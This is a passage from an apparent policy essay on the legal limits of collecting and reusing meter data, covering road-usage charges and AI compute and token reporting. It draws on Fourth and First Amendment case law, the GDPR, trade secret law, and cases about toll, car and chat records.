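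Cost keeps most people with the large providers for now. One reply to Crapis and Buterin puts the hardware for a leading model at roughly $50,000. Someone who pays $3 a month in token tax would need almost 1,400 years to recover that, so the tax alone would drive few households away. But smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, and closer monitoring would give people a reason to accept their weaker answers. Some would switch only for privacy, but the people whom filters and police reports are meant to catch would have the strongest reason to switch.

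## Legal limits on collecting meter data and using it for other purposes

Meter data collected for billing can be used as evidence in a murder trial or a divorce. In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to carry out a search, and a judge should grant one only if they show a fair probability of finding evidence. The amendment doesn't restrict police when they get information in a way that the courts don't regard as a search, so many disputes over meter data are about what counts as one.

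### From dialled numbers to phone locations

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a majority of the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they had a phone company record the numbers a suspect dialed. In March 1976, Baltimore police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then threatening her by phone. They had no warrant, but at their request the phone company installed a pen register, a device that records the numbers a person dials but not what anyone says. It recorded a call from Smith's home to the victim's. The majority reasoned that callers know the company needs the number to connect them and keeps records for billing, so they accept the risk that it will tell the police. The court had used the same reasoning for bank records in 1976, and lawyers call it the third-party doctrine.

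A usage total fits this doctrine well because a driver knows that her account manager counts her miles, and a cloud customer knows that the provider counts chip-hours. But Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that people who give a company facts for a limited purpose need not expect it to release those facts for other purposes. He added that nobody freely accepts that risk when the only alternative is to do without a phone.

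The court moved towards Marshall's view once police could track people electronically. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass on his property. Five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that tracking him for so long invaded his privacy, even though he drove on public roads.

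In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2018) applied that idea to records held by a company. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records located him about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than dialled numbers, and that people hardly choose to share them because modern life requires a phone. The court left open whether police could get a shorter record without a warrant.

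The Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police in Virginia wanted to know whose phones had been near a credit union when a man robbed it of $195,000. They got a warrant for Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position every two minutes to within about 20 metres. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the building, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

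The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. It reasoned that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves switching something on. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports a 6–3 vote, with five of the six justices in the majority joining the main opinion.

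Police would now probably need a warrant under the Constitution to get one afternoon of a driver's GPS records from an account manager, even in a state without Oregon's privacy statute. One argument against requiring a warrant is that a mileage meter follows a car, which other people can see, while a phone goes with its owner into bedrooms and clinics. Another is that Oregon's drivers can choose a method without GPS, so their consent to GPS means more than a tap on one of Google's repeated prompts.

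Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, reached the same result through property law. Google called the records "your" information in its agreement, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them, so Gorsuch considered them Chatrie's belongings. Under that approach, a driver's statutory rights to inspect, correct and delete her data would strengthen her claim to constitutional protection. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito replied that people don't own the historical facts of where they were at a given hour.

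Even a successful claim may not help the person who makes it. The trial court had found the warrant invalid but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left both the warrant's validity and the good-faith question to the lower court, and Alito thought Chatrie had almost no chance of getting the evidence excluded.

Regulators also demand records. In his dissent in *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) distinguished between officers searching through someone's papers and an order requiring a company to produce its own. He worried about document demands from agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Courts judge these demands by a looser standard of reasonableness. An AI regulator collecting compute reports would be more like that agency than like a detective. *Chatrie* concerned a criminal investigation, so it probably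 doesn't mean that a regulator needs a warrant for every report.

### What a smart electricity meter can reveal

The closest American case on metering itself concerns household electricity. The city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, replaced its old meters with ones that took a reading every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 a month instead of one. It kept the readings for up to three years and did not let residents refuse the new meters. A residents' group sued.

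In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting electricity readings from smart meters was a search. A refrigerator, a television and a grow light each draw power in a recognisable pattern, so an analyst could work out what a household owned and when its members slept, ate and went out. For the purpose of the appeal, the court accepted as true what the group that sued had claimed about this analysis, so nobody had to prove at that stage how well it worked on Naperville's data.

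The city argued that residents had shared the data voluntarily by buying electricity. The judges answered that the utility belonged to the city, so no third party was involved, and that residents had not agreed to constant monitoring just by having electricity at home.

The Seventh Circuit allowed the search without a warrant, mainly because of its purpose. Utility staff, not police, collected the readings, and the city's own rules required a warrant or court order before the readings were shared. The meters also helped the utility restore power after a failure, charge less when demand was low and send out fewer meter readers. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

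The court therefore treated the collection as a search partly because of the reading interval, and found the search lawful partly because of its purpose. In 2011, another federal appeals court had let police obtain a household's monthly readings from a utility without a warrant. *Chatrie* has since narrowed the third-party doctrine, which makes the 2011 decision less secure, but one figure a month still resembles a phone bill much more than a location trace.

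Part of the reasoning may not last. The law professor Orin Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the ruling holds at least until smart meters come into general public use. This condition comes from a 2001 Supreme Court case about thermal cameras, which gave special protection against devices the public does not ordinarily have. It produces an odd result for smart meters, because a meter reveals just as much about a family when all the neighbours have one too.

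For AI, the case suggests that courts might treat a monthly token total differently from minute-by-minute counts. A government would struggle to show that it needs minute-by-minute counts from each household to collect a quarterly tax. The privacy argument is weaker for a data centre, where frequent readings reveal business activity rather than family life.

### Compute totals and encrypted content

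Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies these rules to cloud companies. Lu wrote before *Chatrie*. The article's main conclusions depend on what the government asks for:

| Demand | Fourth Amendment (searches) | First Amendment (speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals and billing data | Probably no protection | Probably lawful |
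| A judgement about whether a model is dangerous | Depends on whether the provider must look at content | May be unlawful forced speech |
| Encrypted code or data | Probably protected | Forcing the provider to build a decryption tool is probably unlawful |

Lu applies *Smith* to compute totals. Providers record how much compute a customer buys because they need the figure for billing and managing their machines, just as the phone company needed the dialled number. This reasoning seems right for a monthly total, but Lu extends it to usage logs, and a detailed log can record what the customer does. *Naperville* and *Chatrie* give a customer grounds to argue that detailed logs should be treated differently, although the argument would be stronger for a person at home than for a company with 30,000 chips.

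The argument for protecting customers' content starts with the tools they use to secure it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer hardware that hides data from the cloud company even while a program is using it. Lu compares using these protections to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy.

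Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared an encrypted file to a letter in a foreign language, which police may translate if they lawfully hold it. Lu's sources reply that anyone can learn a language, but a good key is practically impossible to guess, so encryption shuts other people out as well as disguising the text. This seems convincing as a description of encryption, but it does not fully answer Kerr's legal point, which is about what police may do with something they already hold.

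*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's conclusion about content but doesn't settle the dispute over encryption. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It didn't require the user to have encrypted anything. A court could protect a customer's training data on the same basis.

Other rules could still defeat the claim. Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* cites a 1987 case that allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. AI development is not one yet, but more regulation could make it one. Foreign customers may also have less protection. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Data on an American server differs from a home abroad, but the 2024 cloud rule was specifically about foreign customers,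 so this exception could affect many of the people the rule covered.

It is also unclear whether the law protects the text of ordinary prompts. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in unprotected Google search records (Fallon 2026). Asking a chatbot about a symptom is much like searching for it. *Chatrie* came later and from a higher court, but it was about location, so a judge could still follow *Kurtz* in cases about searches or prompts.

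### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can search its customers' files without violating it. But if the government makes the company search them, the company becomes the government's agent and the amendment applies.

Courts have worked out this distinction mostly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan for them. Lu reads the 2024 cloud rule the same way, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to actively monitor for them. But Lu also says that a duty to flag models by their capabilities would involve looking at more than compute. If officials punished a provider for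 failing to notice a dangerous model, it would be hard to argue that the provider searched by choice.

Two federal appeals courts have held that police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed, while two others disagree. If a cloud company's software flagged a suspicious training run, an official who opened the customer's code without a warrant could face the same objection.

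A company could try to avoid the problem by getting its customers' consent in the terms of service. Courts are also divided on whether this works. One held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to scans of his stored files. Another found that customers kept their right to privacy even though their email provider had the right to read their messages. Lu found that none of the three large cloud companies' terms clearly announce monitoring for law enforcement.

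Providers could add such a clause at any time, perhaps because a regulator asked them to. Marshall's dissent in *Smith* warned that if privacy depends on what people have been told to expect, the government can reduce it simply by announcing that it will watch. A court that took his point seriously would give little weight to a clause that every provider adopted at once and no customer could refuse.

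### Reports, judgements and decryption tools

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a company can challenge a duty to report. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose commercial information if it is factual and uncontroversial, not too burdensome, and reasonably related to a substantial public interest. Lu expects that a duty to report the customer, the date and the amount of compute used would pass this test. The provider already has the information, and national security is a strong public interest.

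A FLOP total is less clearly factual than a bill, because it may depend on a guess about utilisation. A regulator could avoid a dispute over this by asking for chip-hours, or for an estimate and the method behind it. A company could also object that the test comes from a case about advertising, although Lu finds that several appeals courts now apply it more widely.

Requiring a provider to say whether a model could help criminals is harder to defend. As with the 2024 cloud rule, the provider may have no way to tell, so its answer is an opinion. Lu thinks courts may therefore apply a stricter test. A 2024 appeals court decision against a California law gives this some support. The law made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and the judges thought it probably forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

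But the argument against forced judgements may be too broad. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and deciding what is suspicious is also a judgement. A confidential report to a regulator also doesn't force a company to say anything publicly. If forced judgements were generally unlawful, the state AI laws that require developers to summarise their risk assessments would be at legal risk too. A court might well accept a duty to report specific warning signs but reject a duty to declare a customer's model dangerous.

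Lu's boldest claim is that ordering a cloud company to break its encryption would be forced speech. Apple objected on these grounds in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for it to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never decided the question. Some judges have held that computer code can be speech. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so an order to break it would make the company contradict itself. A backdoor into every customer's data would also be far broader than necessary, since hardly any customers are training dangerous models. Those few could evade it by encrypting their work themselves or splitting it into smaller jobs.

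Critics reply that most code performs a function and expresses nothing. If advertising a feature made it speech, a carmaker that advertised its brakes could resist a brake recall on free-speech grounds. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them, which counts against Lu's argument. The point about breadth seems stronger than the point about speech, and it would be a good reason for a legislature to reject a general backdoor even if a court would allow one.

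Lu recommends asking only for objective measures of compute, but acknowledges that the scheme may be less useful if the regulator receives less information.

### European data protection and trade secrets

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, whether or not anyone has carried out a search. Two of its principles directly limit what meter data can be collected and how it can be used. Purpose limitation means that whoever collects the data must state a specific purpose and not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with it. Data minimisation means collecting no more than that purpose requires.

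Collecting a GPS trace would be hard to justify under the minimisation principle if drivers paid one flat rate per kilometre, with no exemption for driving abroad. But the data that the principle allows depends on the purpose, which the legislature chooses, and some pricing rules need location data. National laws can also override purpose limitation for aims such as preventing crime, as long as the exception is necessary and proportionate. Writing a narrow purpose into the law that creates the meter is therefore more useful than relying on the general principle alone.

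The GDPR protects data about people, so it would cover a list of the engineers who ran a training job but not a laboratory's total training compute. To protect company information, companies have to rely on trade secret law, which covers valuable information that they take reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law does not usually excuse them from reporting to a regulator, but it can stop the regulator from publishing what they report.

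In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's secret data as property and held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had a much weaker claim for data it submitted after the law made clear that such data could be disclosed. AI developers therefore have good reason to want confidentiality written into a reporting law before they file anything. A regulator can further reduce the risk of disclosure by asking only whether a total is above a threshold.

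### Meter data in other hands

Toll records were among the first road data used for a second purpose. In August 2007, the Associated Press surveyed the 12 states that then used E-ZPass, an electronic toll system. Agencies in seven states released records under court orders in both criminal and civil cases, including divorces, while those in four others released them only in criminal cases. In a divorce, a lawyer could use a toll record to show that the other spouse was in New Jersey on an evening when he claimed to be at a meeting in New York.

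In April 2007, a New Jersey jury convicted Melanie McGuire of murdering her husband. Prosecutors used toll records of trips to Delaware, and told the jury that she had tried to get the charges removed from her account. Few people would object to that use, but an agency that keeps toll records for murder cases has to keep every driver's, and those records are then available for less serious disputes too.

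Germany chose the opposite rule for its motorway toll on lorries. The original law limited use of the data to running the toll, but in August 2003 a court in Gummersbach ordered the data released to help find a stolen lorry. Parliament responded in 2004 by adding that nobody could hand over, use or seize the data under any other law.

The ban kept the police from using toll records that might have identified a lorry driver who shot at other vehicles on German motorways for several years, hitting hundreds of them. But the statute did not stop the police from setting up their own number plate readers beside the motorways and recording everyone who drove past. They compared these records with the places where shots had hit, and arrested him in June 2013. The head of the federal police then called for access to toll data in serious cases.

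Car companies have sold data without any police involvement. In March 2024, the *New York Times* reported that General Motors had been passing on drivers' data to companies that supply data to insurers. Some drivers found out only when their insurance became more expensive. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case alleging that GM had collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and had used a misleading sign-up process for a feature meant to help them drive better.

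GM settled, and the commission made its order final in January 2026. The order bars GM from giving location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires the driver's clear consent for most other uses, but it imposes no fine. The case was about deception and the lack of informed consent, so it does not establish that selling such data is always illegal. If a road agency takes odometer readings from a carmaker's data link, limiting what the agency receives does not limit what the carmaker sells.

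Chat records have also become evidence in a lawsuit that did not involve the people who wrote them. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered most ordinary accounts but not enterprise customers, or developers whose contracts meant OpenAI kept none of their data. One user tried to join the case and called the order mass surveillance, but Wang denied his request.

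OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The lawyers can use the sample only for the lawsuit. Even without names, some of the conversations could reveal who wrote them.

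### What would defeat each safeguard

These cases show how different kinds of protection can fail:

| Safeguard | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A company's privacy policy | A new policy, a broken promise or a legal order |
| Statute | Germany's ban on other uses of toll data | An amendment, or a court that reads it narrowly |
| Early deletion | OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleted chats | An order to preserve the data before the deadline |
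| Never collecting | An odometer with no location data | A new duty or order to start collecting |

A promise is the weakest of these because the organisation that benefits from the data usually writes it. The law can also override it. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, allow the company to disclose customer content when a law or binding order requires it. A promise still has some value because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers. But the commission usually acts after the data has been shared, and it cannot undo what an insurer, for example, has already learned from it.

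A statute is harder to change and binds people who never signed a contract. The German example also shows that wording matters. A general statement of purpose did not stop the Gummersbach court, but an explicit ban on seizure left later courts with much less discretion. An American state can write a similar rule for its own agencies and courts, but a federal law or a federal court's order could override it. Legislatures can also change their minds after a terrible crime, when the case for opening the records is most persuasive.

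Early deletion protects people even if a later legislature or company wants the data, because no order can recover a deleted record. Until then, a court can order a company to keep its existing records and any it collects later, as happened to OpenAI. Oregon's account managers would face the same problem with location records they had not yet destroyed. A shorter deletion deadline reduces the amount of data at risk, and a law could tell courts to exempt the records of people unconnected to a case.

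Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved Location History records from its own servers to people's phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion. Police can still get a warrant to search a particular phone, but they need a suspect first.

A company that doesn't collect a kind of data can still be ordered to start. In *Smith*, the phone company did not usually record local calls, but at the police's request it used a pen register to record one man's. The court held that whether the company normally kept such records made no constitutional difference. An AI company that discards the times of requests could start logging them for one account tomorrow. Doing the same to a car with only an odometer would be harder, because police would have to attach their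 own tracker, which is a search under *Jones*.
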